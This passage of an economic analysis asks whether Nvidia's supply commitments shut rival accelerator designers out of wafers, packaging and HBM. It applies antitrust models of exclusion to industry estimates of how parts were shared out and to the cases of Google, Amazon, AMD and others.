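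Set-up costs make exclusion easier. Suppose the rival must spend 50 on designing its chip, and a steady income of 1 a year is worth 10 today. The rival's 15 a year is worth 150, so after the design cost it can offer a supplier at most 100. The vendor's 45 a year is worth 450, so it could pay four suppliers 100 each and have 50 left.

When the condition holds, exclusion is possible but not certain. Asker and Bar-Isaac prove that the same model always has another equilibrium, in which the newcomer enters and pays suppliers nothing. If each supplier expects another one to serve the newcomer, it expects the incumbent's payments to stop anyway, so it loses nothing by serving the newcomer too. Asker and Bar-Isaac find the exclusionary outcome more plausible because the incumbent and its partners both earn more from it.

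In the 1890s, wholesale grocers themselves proposed an arrangement to the American Sugar Trust, presenting it as a way to share profits and keep out a rival refiner. Which side suggested a deal is therefore weak evidence of its purpose.

### What is different about chip suppliers

Retailers in the model earn nothing apart from the incumbent's payments, so they risk their whole profit by helping a newcomer. A foundry or memory maker has its own market power and other customers, so it has a reason to protect the vendor only if it would lose some of its income when a rival entered.

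TSMC earns rent on Nvidia's chips, but little of it appears to depend on Nvidia's dominance. TSMC charges roughly the same for a wafer whoever buys it, so if AMD took a tenth of Nvidia's orders, TSMC would earn about as much as before.

Nvidia could afford to pay its suppliers more to keep a rival out. Suppose a successful rival would cut Nvidia's operating income by a fifth, or $15.5 billion in a quarter like that of October 2026. On our earlier assumption, Nvidia's payments to TSMC, board makers and others came to about $14.6 billion, so it could have doubled them and still gained by keeping the rival out. TSMC's wafer prices hardly moved, so Nvidia doesn't seem to be buying its loyalty with higher prices. In memory, Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia probably gets preferential access and pricing on its SOCAMM modules, which would mean the supplier is giving Nvidia a discount rather than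 receiving a share of its profits. Nvidia could still reward suppliers in less visible ways, such as larger volumes or prepayments.

Suppliers also benefit from having a second customer because it makes them less dependent on the dominant vendor's orders. Suppose each supplier in the invented case values this at 10 a year, on top of the rival's payment. The vendor then has to pay each supplier 25 to exclude the rival. Exclusion is still profitable with one supplier, but with two it costs 50 and gains only 45.

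TSMC seems to have acted on this interest in July 2024, when Taiwanese media reported that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had asked it for a packaging line that would serve only Nvidia. According to TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Rumored to Request CoWoS Dedicated Line, but TSMC Declines* (2024), TSMC refused.

In many foreclosure models, the supplier has a further motive because it competes with its own customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) analyses AI companies that sell access to their models and also run their own applications. Such a company gains customers by giving rival applications worse service, but it loses fees when those rivals leave. TSMC sells no accelerators of its own, so it would lose orders from the vendor's rivals without gaining customers, and only a share of the vendor's profit could give it a reason to shut them out.

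### Why entry may not lower prices during a shortage

The invented case assumes that entry reduces the industry's profit from 100 to 70. Asker and Bar-Isaac make such a fall in profit a condition for exclusion, but it may not happen in a shortage.

Suppose there is enough memory for 100 accelerators, and buyers want exactly 100 at a price of $40,000. The dominant vendor sells all of them. A rival then gets the memory for 20 and makes an equally good chip. The vendor can now build only 80, so the total is still 100 and the price is still $40,000. Buyers gain only if the rival gets more computing out of the same memory. A hyperscaler that designs its own chip avoids Nvidia's markup, but in this example the hyperscaler is the rival, and the saving is its profit.

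In the invented case, industry profit would stay at 100 after entry, with 85 for the vendor and 15 for the rival. Entry would then cost the vendor only 15, which is the most the rival could offer a supplier. The vendor would break even if it had to pay one supplier to exclude the rival, and lose money if it had to pay two or more. In general, a vendor can profitably pay a single supplier to exclude a rival only if entry reduces the two vendors' combined profit.

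During a shortage, suppliers have even less reason to help the dominant vendor keep rivals out. A second vendor with good chips would bid up the price of memory, so a memory maker that turned it away would lose some of the extra profit it could earn from the shortage.

A dominant vendor has more to gain from keeping a rival out once new plants open, because total output can then grow and the rival's chips would add to supply and push prices down. Counterpoint expects the main new memory plants to start producing in 2028, and Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Contracts that do little harm to rivals now could therefore harm them much more in their last years.

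### Who has to be compensated

In 1956 Aaron Director and Edward Levi of the University of Chicago began an argument against all theories of this kind, and Richard Posner and Robert Bork developed it in the 1970s. They argued that a customer won't sign an exclusive contract unless the seller compensates it for losing access to cheaper rivals, and that this compensation costs the seller more than the monopoly is worth.

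The demand from the earlier example of two markups shows why. Buyers want 100 − P accelerators at a price of P thousand dollars, and each costs $20,000 to make. Competition would bring the price down to $20,000, and a monopolist would charge $60,000.

| | Price of 20 | Price of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 80 | 40 |
| Buyers' surplus | 3,200 | 800 |
| Seller's profit | 0 | 1,600 |

Monopoly costs the buyers 2,400 and earns the seller 1,600, so the seller can't pay them enough to accept it. The difference of 800 is the value lost because 40 chips aren't made.

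Suppliers are cheaper to compensate than buyers. In the invented case, entry costs the vendor 45, of which 15 goes to the rival and 30 to buyers. The vendor has to offer the supplier only enough to match the rival's 15, because the buyers who would lose 30 aren't part of the deal and get no compensation. The Chicago argument therefore fails when there is only one supplier, but it becomes stronger as the number of suppliers grows.

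A written exclusivity clause wouldn't prove harm either. *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive* (Gratz and Reisinger, 2011) describes a setting in which exclusive contracts lower consumer prices.

### Signing up enough of the market

A vendor may not need to pay much to keep out a rival that needs a minimum scale. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a market with 100 customers and a rival that must serve at least 15 to cover its costs. A monopolist that signs 86 of them to exclusive contracts leaves only 14, so the rival stays out. If each customer expects the others to sign, it expects no rival to appear and gives up nothing by signing too, so the monopolist might get the signatures for free.

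This also works if the monopolist asks customers one at a time. Suppose it needs 90 of the 100, earns 10 from each customer if the rival stays out, and has to pay 14 to anyone whose refusal would matter. Paying all 90 would cost 1,260, more than the total profit of 1,000. But suppose it has already paid 70 customers. The other 30 are worth 300 to it, so it would pay 280 for the 20 signatures it still needs. The next customers can see that exclusion will succeed without them, so they sign for nothing. By the same reasoning, even the first 70 have no reason to hold out.

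Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston re-examined the theory in 2000 and found that the monopolist does even better when it can offer different customers different terms. Landeo and Spier had people play the game in a laboratory experiment, also published as *Naked Exclusion*. When every buyer got the same offer, letting the buyers talk to each other weakened the seller and got them better terms. Exclusion became more common when the seller could treat buyers differently and the buyers could talk. Secret offers reduced the seller's power to exclude.

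Rasmusen has extended the argument to suppliers. A new chip designer needs enough wafers and memory to recover its design costs, and a dominant vendor that ties up nearly all of both could keep it from getting enough. But the argument's conditions fit memory poorly, because there are three sellers, they have dealt with the same customers for decades, and each knows that its own decision affects the outcome. Their contracts are also secret, which should weaken the vendor's position if the experiment is a guide.

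Another problem is that Nvidia's main rivals are already in the market. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1998) discuss the Lorain Journal, an Ohio newspaper that refused advertisements from anyone who also advertised on a new local radio station. If the station had already invested and would stay on air for years, advertisers would lose something by giving up advertising on it, and the newspaper would have to compensate them. Critics of the case estimated that the boycott reduced the station's revenue by only about 15%. Google, AMD and Amazon have sunk far more into accelerators than a small station sinks into its transmitter, so no supplier can assume that they will leave the market.

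A dominant firm can still gain by keeping an existing rival small. In *Naked Exclusion by a Dominant Supplier*, White notes that exclusion in a later model limits the rival's expansion and requires neither entry costs nor a coordination failure. Limited expansion is the more relevant worry for AI chips, where the question is how many TPUs Google can get rather than whether it can get any.

### Penalties for serving a rival

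In 1987, Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed how a contract between a seller and a buyer can make it harder for a newcomer to enter a market. The buyer agrees to pay the seller a penalty if it later switches, so the newcomer has to offer a price low enough to cover that penalty. In the equivalent contract with a supplier, a memory maker would pay the chip vendor a penalty for each unit it diverted to another customer.

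Suppose a gigabyte of memory is worth $50 to the vendor, the vendor pays $50 for it, and the penalty is $20. A rival then has to offer at least $70.

| Value of the memory to the rival | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | The vendor keeps it | The vendor keeps it |
| $60 | The rival buys it | The vendor keeps it |
| $90 | The rival buys it | The rival buys it, and the vendor collects $20 |

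In the last row, the penalty takes money from the rival without blocking it. The damage occurs in the middle row, where the memory doesn't go to the firm that would use it best. The two parties accept that risk because they set the penalty before they know what the rival will be able to pay.

If a rival offered $60, the vendor and the memory maker could also renegotiate, waiving the penalty and sharing the extra $10. Spier and Whinston, in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract* (1995), found that renegotiation alone removes the problem, but the problem returns when the seller also has to invest specifically for the buyer and the entrant has market power. Memory makers do invest for particular customers, so this version of the model may fit them better than the original.

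Moen and Riis raised another objection in *Efficient Exclusion* (2010). If many firms might enter and each must spend money to do so, a high penalty discourages them from trying. Fewer rivals enter and pay it, so the penalty becomes less attractive to the vendor and its supplier.

Take-or-pay terms, the promises we know most about, bind the buyer and don't penalize a memory maker for also selling to AMD. For this theory to apply, a contract would need a term that punishes the supplier, such as damages for late delivery so large that the supplier can't release promised wafers to anyone else. Nvidia has disclosed no such term.

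### Buying up a scarce input

A dominant firm can also hurt rivals by raising the price of their inputs. Salop and Scheffman called attention to this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), and their *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986) shows that it is profitable if it raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. For example, if more expensive memory leads rivals to raise their chip prices by $800 and adds $500 to the dominant firm's cost per chip, the firm can match the increase and earn another $300 per chip. Unlike predatory pricing, this doesn't require the firm to sell at a loss or drive anyone out.

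In one of their examples, the supply of a part is fixed. The dominant firm doesn't need the part, but its rivals need one for each product. The table applies their formulas, assuming that buyers want 100 − P products at a price of P, 30 parts exist, the dominant firm's cost is 10 per product, and the rivals' other costs rise by 1 with each further unit.

| | Buys no parts | Buys 10 parts and leaves them unused |
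|---|---|---|
| Price of a part | 10 | 20 |
| Rivals' output | 30 | 20 |
| Dominant firm's output | 30 | 40 |
| Price of the product | 40 | 40 |
| Part makers' revenue | 300 | 600 |
| Dominant firm's profit | 900 | 1,000 |

The rivals lose a third of their sales and the suppliers double their revenue, but customers notice no change. The suppliers don't need to agree to this outcome, because they sell to the highest bidder. An authority that looked only at the product's price would miss these shifts in sales and revenue.

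Nvidia differs from this firm because it needs the same memory as its rivals, and leaving HBM unused would reduce the number of accelerators it could sell. It would gain more from asymmetric contracts. Salop and Scheffman show that a firm that makes part of its own input suffers less from a price rise than rivals who buy all of theirs. A long-term contract at a fixed price has the same effect. If a vendor has fixed the price of 60% of its memory and the market price rises by $10,000 per accelerator, its average cost rises by $4,000, while the cost to rivals who buy all their memory at the market price rises by $10,000. We don't know whether Nvidia's contracts fix prices.

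Riordan's *Anticompetitive Vertical Integration by a Dominant Firm* (1998) studies what happens when a dominant firm buys into its input industry. In the model, the prices of both the input and the final product rise. Total welfare can still increase if the dominant firm's advantage is large enough, and Riordan derives a test based on market shares and the degree of existing integration. The model assumes a competitive input industry, so no supplier can demand a share of the gain, whereas the three memory makers can and TSMC certainly could. Nvidia also hasn't bought a foundry or a memory maker.

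Salop and Scheffman suggest two ways to detect overbuying. The strict test compares the firm's purchases with those of an ordinary dominant buyer who ignores the effect on rivals. But ordinary dominant buyers purchase too little, so buying more than they would may do some good. The more lenient test asks whether the firm pays more for the input than the input adds to its revenue. If so, the firm is buying at a loss, much like a firm that sells below cost.

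Nvidia passes the lenient test easily. At Bernstein's forecast of $53 per gigabyte, the HBM in a Rubin accelerator would cost about $15,000, and Morgan Stanley put the accelerator's price at $55,000. Nvidia also doesn't appear to have been hoarding memory in 2026, when it was getting less than it wanted and cutting the amount in its designs. The test will be more informative for the parts Nvidia has ordered for 2029 and 2030, because supply may be plentiful by then and Nvidia could have more than it can use.

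### Huang's wish for higher TSMC prices

In June 2024, C.C. Wei, TSMC's new chairman, said he had complained to Huang that Nvidia's products were "so expensive" and was thinking of showing him TSMC's value too. Huang agreed, telling reporters at the Computex trade show that TSMC's prices were too low, according to TechSpot. Business Insider quotes him as saying that a rise would be "consistent with the value that they deliver". TrendForce (2024) reported that Huang would support higher prices for wafers and CoWoS packaging.

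Customers don't normally ask for higher prices, so an obvious suspicion is that one who does wants to raise its rivals' costs. TSMC charges about $2,000 for a B200, and doubling its prices would add less than 7% to the chip's price. If TSMC also charges about $2,000 for a TPU v7, doubling its prices would raise Google's $11,700 cost by about 17%. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected other AI chip customers to follow if Nvidia accepted an increase.

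But the percentages are misleading, because Salop and Scheffman's condition requires the market price to rise by more dollars than Nvidia's own cost does. If every vendor pays $2,000 more per accelerator, competition might raise the market price by up to $2,000, which would just cover Nvidia's increase. Nvidia would gain only if its chips needed fewer wafers than rivals' chips for the same computing.

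The shared-profit theory doesn't fit well either. If TSMC raised prices for everyone, it would earn more from Nvidia's rivals too, and would continue to do so after they had grown, so it would have more reason to serve them than before. A premium that only Nvidia paid, and only while it stayed dominant, would be much more suspicious. Wei's remark was about Nvidia alone, so such a premium was at least conceivable in 2024, but wafer prices stayed fairly stable over the next two years.

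We think a simpler explanation is the most likely. TSMC's bill is a small part of the price Nvidia charges, and Nvidia badly needed more capacity. Paying a little more would have cost Nvidia little and might have helped TSMC justify new plants. Saying so was also a friendly gesture toward a new chairman.

Around the same time, Nvidia was trying to add memory suppliers. Fortune (2024) reported that SK Hynix was its primary HBM supplier and that Nvidia was examining chips from Samsung and Micron. A vendor paying suppliers to shut rivals out of memory would want as few suppliers as possible. But approving Samsung also gave Nvidia a claim on capacity that its rivals might otherwise have used, so this is only weak evidence against exclusion.

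### Commitments as a way to get plants built

Nvidia defends its commitments by arguing that they create supply. Suppose a plant costs 100 and will earn 160 if demand is strong and 20 if it is weak. With equal odds it earns 90 on average, so the supplier doesn't build it. If a vendor guarantees the supplier at least 60 in the bad case, the average rises to 110 and the supplier builds the plant. Rivals lose nothing, even if the vendor takes all of the output, because the plant wouldn't exist without the guarantee.

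Memory makers have good reason to want such guarantees, given SK Hynix's heavy loss in 2023. But the defence holds only if the supplier wouldn't have built the plant without one. Otherwise, the guarantee only moves output from rivals to the vendor. Suppliers are more likely to build without a guarantee when prices are high, as they were in the July 2026 quarter, when Nvidia's commitments more than doubled.

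In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang whether Nvidia's real advantage was that it had locked up years of scarce components. Huang replied that this was "one of the things that we can do that is hard for someone else". He distinguished explicit commitments, which appear in the accounts, from implicit ones. He said he spends much of his time telling suppliers' chief executives how large the industry will become, and that they invest because they know Nvidia can buy their output and sell it on. He said Micron had believed him early, and that Nvidia had also invested in Lumentum and Coherent, which make optical components.

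Patel pressed Huang on whether chip production could keep doubling. Huang said no bottleneck lasts longer than two or three years once suppliers see the demand. His example was CoWoS capacity, which the industry had doubled several times in two years and people had stopped worrying about. Epoch AI's estimates support this example, since the four main designers no longer used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity by late 2025. Memory supports his claim less well because the main new plants are still some way off.

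Suppliers can also reserve new capacity for one customer. *NVIDIA CEO visits Taiwan to secure additional AI chip orders* (TechNode, 2025) reports that in November 2025, after a request from Nvidia, TSMC decided to raise monthly output of 3-nanometre wafers at one site from 100,000 to 160,000. More than 35,000 of the extra wafers were for Nvidia. That leaves fewer than 25,000 extra wafers a month for all other customers, so rivals would still have more than before the expansion. Whether they would have more than they would have had without Nvidia depends on how much capacity TSMC would have built for the other customers.

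Early in 2026 Huang said that Nvidia's needs alone could make TSMC more than double its capacity within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang warns TSMC needs to 'work very hard'*. If that is right, a smaller customer can't offer anything comparable. Suppliers would favour Nvidia for its large orders and good credit, even if it paid them nothing for loyalty. A rival might then struggle to get parts, which could look to the rival exactly like exclusion.

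### Facts that would separate exclusion from efficiency

| What to check | Suggests exclusion | Suggests efficient contracts |
|---|---|---|
| A rival offers the same price and guarantees as Nvidia | The supplier refuses although it has capacity | The supplier accepts or is sold out |
| New capacity | Grows by less than Nvidia reserves | Grows by at least as much |
| Payments to suppliers | Stop if the supplier serves a rival | Depend on volume and delivery |
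| Parts Nvidia has bought | Sit unused | Go into products or to other buyers |
| Length of the contracts | Much longer than the supplier needs to recover its investment | Roughly as long |
| After the shortage ends | Rivals still can't get parts | Rivals can buy freely |

The clearest sign of exclusion is a firm paying a supplier without receiving any goods. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes an allegation that the aluminium maker Alcoa contracted with electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from its competitors. Alcoa bought no electricity under these contracts, so it's hard to see what it was paying for other than the withholding. Nvidia receives goods for its money, which makes any part of the price that pays for exclusion much harder to identify.

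The conditions attached to payments are the next most important evidence. Asker and Bar-Isaac suggest asking whether an arrangement would disappear if a rival entered. A volume discount or a prepayment for new machines would make sense for both sides whoever else was in the market, but a bonus that TSMC would lose by giving AMD more wafers would not. Only the contracts, or testimony from the people who negotiated them, can show which kind of payment a vendor is making.

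Refusals are easier to observe but harder to interpret, because a memory maker that has sold its whole output turns everyone away, including customers it would like to serve. The test works better where a supplier has spare capacity, as TSMC may have had in packaging by late 2025. If TSMC had turned down a rival's packaging order then, at the price Nvidia was paying, a shortage would be a weak explanation. A comparable test in memory will probably have to wait for the new plants.

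## What rival chip designers have been able to buy

If suppliers were keeping parts from Nvidia's rivals, we would expect the rivals' share of wafers, packaging and memory to shrink, or suppliers with spare capacity to refuse the rivals' orders. Chip designers don't publish how much they asked for and how much they got, so the evidence consists of estimates and reports from people in the industry.

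### Who got the parts

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's CoWoS packaging, HBM and leading-edge wafers went to the four largest American accelerator designers. For 2025, the shares of packaging and memory are:

| Designer | CoWoS packaging | HBM, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 59% | 69% |
| Google | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | about 7% | 6% |
| Others, and unused capacity | 13% | 10% |

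Nvidia also used 7.4% of leading-edge wafers, meaning those made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes, and the other three used about 3% between them.

Epoch AI starts from the number of chips each designer sold, allows for the eight weeks or so between packaging and sale, multiplies by the amount of memory or packaging in each chip and divides by world supply. Amazon's Trainium2, for example, carries 96 gigabytes of HBM. Amazon shipped about 1.09 million of them in 2025, but its shipments were growing, so the memory that went into production that year was enough for about 1.2 million:

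1.2 million × 96 GB × $15 = $1.7 billion

That is about 5% of the year's $35 billion HBM market. Epoch AI's full model, which uses its own memory prices and accounts for failed packages, gives 6%.

Other estimates are similar. TrendForce gives Nvidia 68% of HBM, AMD 10%, Google 9% and Amazon 8%, so Nvidia's three rivals together had 27%, compared with 21% in Epoch AI's estimate. Another Epoch AI calculation, which assumes a longer gap between making the dies and selling the chip, gives the four designers over 90% of packaging and 12% of wafers. Epoch AI probably understates Google's and Amazon's shares a little, because it can't count the unfinished chips that their manufacturing partners hold. It has more confidence in its annual figures than in its quarterly ones.

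These shares alone can't show that a designer was short of parts, because Epoch AI calculates them from the designer's sales. If AMD sells few chips, it will appear to have bought few parts, whether suppliers or customers turned it down. Comparing the shares with sales does show how much computing each designer gets from its parts. Among the four designers, Nvidia had about 67% of the packaging and 77% of the memory in 2025. It had 61% of the computing capacity sold in the third quarter, in a count that also includes Huawei. So on paper Nvidia got no more computing from its parts than its rivals did, and its 77% share of buyers' spending comes mostly from its higher prices.

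The change from 2024 to 2025 is more useful, because memory became very scarce in that time. We can work out the sums from Epoch AI's totals:

| HBM purchases | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $8.4 billion (46%) | $24.3 billion (69%) |
| Google, AMD and Amazon | $3.7 billion (21%) | $7.2 billion (21%) |
| Everyone else | $5.9 billion (33%) | $3.5 billion (10%) |

Nvidia's share rose by 23 percentage points, while the combined share of Google, AMD and Amazon didn't fall. Nvidia's gain came from everyone else's share, and a large part of it from Chinese companies, which stockpiled HBM in December 2024, just before American export controls took effect, and bought much less afterwards. The last row is a remainder, so it also contains Epoch AI's errors. The three rivals may still have wanted more memory than they got, but Nvidia doesn't seem to have grown at their expense.

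Its rivals did lose ground in packaging:

| CoWoS wafers | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 187,000 | 377,000 | 102% | 65% |
| Google | 51,000 | 81,000 | 59% | 10% |
| AMD | 49,000 | 55,000 | 12% | 2% |
| TSMC's total | 350,000 | 644,000 | 84% | |

Packaging was not scarce for Nvidia's rivals for most of 2025. Nvidia's Blackwell needs a newer version of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, CoWoS-L, which stayed in short supply all year. TPUs, AMD's chips and Trainium use an older version, CoWoS-S, and by the middle of the year some of it was reportedly unsold. AMD could probably have bought more.

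### Google's TPU

Google's dealings with TSMC are the closest thing we have to a test of whether suppliers turn away rival chip designers. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, described them in a March 2026 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Dylan Patel*. Early in the third quarter of 2025, Google's TPU capacity rose several times within six weeks, after requests so sudden that Google had to explain them to TSMC. Much of the increase was for Anthropic, which was buying about a million TPUs. Demand for Google's own AI products then grew quickly and Google asked for more capacity, but TSMC said it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026.

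According to Dylan Patel, Nvidia got most of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers because it asked earlier, with orders it couldn't cancel and possibly deposits. In his account, TSMC also checked that circuit-board and memory makers could supply enough to finish Nvidia's chips. Google and Amazon asked later, partly because some of their chips were running late. Patel inferred this from wafer orders and data-centre contracts, and he says he doesn't know exactly what happened.

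If this is right, TSMC refused Google because its plants were full, months after giving it a large increase. A foundry protecting Nvidia would be unlikely to have granted that increase, particularly when the extra TPUs were going to an outside buyer that would otherwise have needed Nvidia chips. But early orders can shut out later ones without anyone intending it. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to have more than 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2027.

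Google still held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to its TPUs, according to Epoch AI. TPU shipments were almost flat in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is consistent with a tight allocation, although newer chips raised the total capacity shipped. In November 2026, DIGITIMES's *TPU成雲端AI晶片市場二把手 聯發科拚上位ASIC獨家供應商* (2026) quoted supply-chain sources who said that TPU orders now put Google steadily among the top three customers. *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) reports that Google is also adding chip-design partners beyond Broadcom and Taiwan's MediaTek for a later generation. That may lower what Google pays for design work, but it doesn't increase the supply of wafers.

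### Amazon's Trainium

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's shipments of Trainium2 grew steadily through 2025, from about 210,000 chips in the first quarter to 335,000 in the last. Dylan Patel says that delays to Amazon's chips weakened its claim on 3-nanometre wafers.

He also says TSMC favours products whose demand it considers less risky, a preference that has nothing to do with Nvidia. Amazon's ordinary server processor, Graviton, is made on the same 3-nanometre process as its newer Trainium chips, but TSMC is keener to supply wafers for Graviton. It sees server processors as a steadier business, and would rather serve steady customers first than build up a business that might collapse. AMD's processors also get better treatment than its accelerators.

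Amazon's access to TSMC's manufacturing capacity improved in 2026. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that Amazon had more AI chip designs ready for manufacture and that TSMC had given its chip unit, Annapurna, more 3-nanometre capacity. Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced plants. Amazon is also still buying from Nvidia, which announced in August 2026 that Amazon would install another 2 million of its GPUs by the middle of 2028, an average of 250,000 a quarter.

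### AMD and the warrants it gave OpenAI

AMD, by contrast, had chips it couldn't sell. Its stock of finished products doubled from $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion during 2025 and reached $2.5 billion in March 2026. That figure covers everything AMD makes, and Epoch AI guesses that accelerators account for 40% of it, with a range of 15% to 70%. At 40%, they would be about $1 billion at cost. AMD sold roughly $7.2 billion of accelerators in 2025.

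Demand for AMD's MI325X chip was weaker than expected, and American export controls stopped the company from selling its MI308X to China. AMD wrote off $800 million of MI308X chips, then recovered $360 million when it got licences. Since AMD had chips it couldn't sell, a shortage of parts wasn't its main problem, though some of the unsold stock may have been in transit or waiting for customers' approval.

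In October 2025 AMD found a large buyer by giving away part of itself. OpenAI agreed to buy accelerators that will draw six gigawatts of power, and AMD granted it warrants, or rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI receives them in stages as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. At $200 a share, about the price just after the announcement, the full grant would be worth

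160 million × $200 = $32 billion

or $5.3 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia earned about $25 billion per gigawatt with Blackwell, so the grant is equivalent to a discount of about a fifth on Nvidia's prices, and more if AMD's own prices are lower.

The deal also creates a new supply problem for AMD. Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers. If AMD's chips need about as many, six gigawatts would take 330,000 wafers, roughly a quarter of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025.

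Like AMD, Google and Amazon have paid for demand. Both invested heavily in Anthropic before it became one of the main users of their chips. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that growth in both TPUs and Trainium was "100% Anthropic", and that Nvidia hadn't been in a position to make such an investment at the time. He had an interest in describing his competitors' success as a single exception. But Dylan Patel's account of Google's wafer requests also centres on Anthropic, so Huang was probably right that one customer made a very large difference.

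### Broadcom and OpenAI's own chip

Broadcom's accelerator business depends heavily on Google's TPU. For the quarter that ended in the spring of 2026, Broadcom forecast AI revenue of $10.7 billion. Epoch AI subtracts 40% for networking equipment and assumes that Google accounts for 85% of the rest, which leaves less than $1 billion from all of Broadcom's other accelerator customers.

In December 2026 Broadcom was short of optical components and circuit boards as well as wafers and advanced packaging, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*. A missing circuit board can delay an accelerator just as a missing wafer can. We don't know whether Nvidia's investments in makers of optical components give it priority over Broadcom.

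Huang argued in April 2026 that custom chips save their buyers little, because the companies that design them earn gross margins of about 65%, against about 70% for Nvidia. This holds only if the chips cost the same to make. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $14,300 at a 65% margin and $16,700 at a 70% margin, so the buyer saves 14%. Epoch AI's prices, $11,700 for a TPU v7 and $43,000 for a B300, imply a far larger saving. The B300 costs more partly because it has more memory and its price includes server parts, but the difference in margins is too small to explain the price gap.

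OpenAI is another Broadcom customer. The two companies announced in October 2025 that they would deploy ten gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators by the end of 2029. In August 2026 OpenAI presented a chip called Jalapeño and claimed that it outperformed Blackwell, which Nvidia had just begun to replace with Rubin. We know of no figures for how many chips OpenAI has ordered or received, so we have no evidence yet that suppliers have turned it away.

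OpenAI has committed to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment through 2030, according to Nvidia. That includes the 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio, which will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively in return for Nvidia's guarantee. This is the clearest exclusive arrangement on the public record, and it covers a customer's site rather than a supplier's plant. OpenAI also plans 6 gigawatts from AMD and 10 from Broadcom, for a total of 28, so the exclusive site is about 15% of its planned capacity. Rivals would have plenty of room if OpenAI built everything, but if it cut its plans, the sites Nvidia has guaranteed would probably be among the last it dropped.

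### Accelerators that need no HBM

A designer can also avoid the scarcest part. Accelerators from the American start-ups Cerebras and Groq keep the model in SRAM, a kind of memory built into the processor itself, and need neither HBM nor CoWoS. SRAM is extremely fast, but it takes up a lot of silicon. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes one byte, so the model fills 1,000 gigabytes:

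| Accelerator | Memory on each | Number needed to hold the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB of HBM | 4 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB of SRAM | 23 |
| Groq's first chip | 0.23 GB of SRAM | about 4,350 |

Each Cerebras chip is the size of a whole wafer, so the model takes up 23 leading-edge wafers, while four B300s use about a fifth of one. These designs replace scarce memory with large amounts of logic silicon. That makes sense when memory is the bottleneck, but much less sense when wafers are. The designs can use older processes, since SRAM has hardly shrunk in recent generations. GlobalFoundries made Groq's first chip on its 14-nanometre process.

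Buyers have chosen them for their speed. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras, which is much less than the rest of its planned capacity but enough to keep an independent designer in business.

Groq is no longer much of a rival. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to its technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff, in a deal that press reports valued at about $20 billion. By August 2026 Nvidia had a rack-scale system, the Groq 3 LPX, in full production, and its first customer was the cloud company Nebius. Nvidia said the system generated text almost four times as fast as the next best alternative. Huang described it as an add-on for services that can charge more for speed, because it handles fewer users at once and costs more per word. He expected the vast majority of data centres to use only Rubin.

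The deal removed one of the two best-known designers that could grow without HBM. Others can still license the technology, though without the people who invented it. Nvidia had a product on sale within eight months, which suggests that it wanted the technology for itself, but outsiders can't tell how much it also wanted to remove a competitor.

### Samsung and Intel as alternative foundries

Google has also looked for other manufacturers. *Google's TPU diversification challenges MediaTek and other ASIC partners* (Liu, 2026) describes reports that Google will use Intel's EMIB packaging for its next TPU and plans to have Samsung make some of the wafers. EMIB connects the dies through small silicon bridges in the base of the package, while CoWoS usually puts a larger layer under all the dies.

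Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below, with a range of 85% to 95%. The remaining 10% would be about 380,000 wafers in 2025, more than the roughly 280,000 that Nvidia used for its accelerators. But Samsung and Intel need much of that capacity for their own products, and a designer has to redo a chip's physical layout for each foundry's process. A large customer can afford to do this, but a start-up usually has to choose one foundry.

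Dylan Patel says that Apple, like Nvidia's competitors, is talking to other manufacturers. He attributes this to AI orders squeezing Apple's supply at TSMC. Apple doesn't sell AI accelerators, so nobody would gain from shutting it out of that market. A general shortage explains Apple's trouble and may explain much of Google's.

### CUDA, networking and the installed base

AMD's unsold chips suggest that it faces barriers unrelated to the supply of parts. The best known is CUDA, the platform Nvidia launched in 2007 for programming its chips. CUDA includes a programming language, tools, and large libraries of kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying matrices. Most AI developers work in a framework such as PyTorch and never write a kernel, but these frameworks rely on kernels that have been tuned for Nvidia's hardware for years. Developers who switch to another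 accelerator may have to replace some of those kernels and track down new bugs.

Huang argues that developers can trust CUDA, so when something breaks, the fault is more likely to be in their own code. Software written for CUDA also runs on several hundred million Nvidia GPUs already in use, and in every cloud, so a developer can choose Nvidia before deciding which cloud company to rent from.

The cost of switching is roughly the same for a large buyer as for a small one, while the saving grows with the amount spent. Suppose that adapting software to a cheaper accelerator costs $200 million a year in engineers, and that the accelerator does the same work for 30% less:

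| Yearly spending on accelerators | Saving | Saving after software costs |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $30 million | −$170 million |
| $667 million | $200 million | $0 |
| $20 billion | $6 billion | $5.8 billion |

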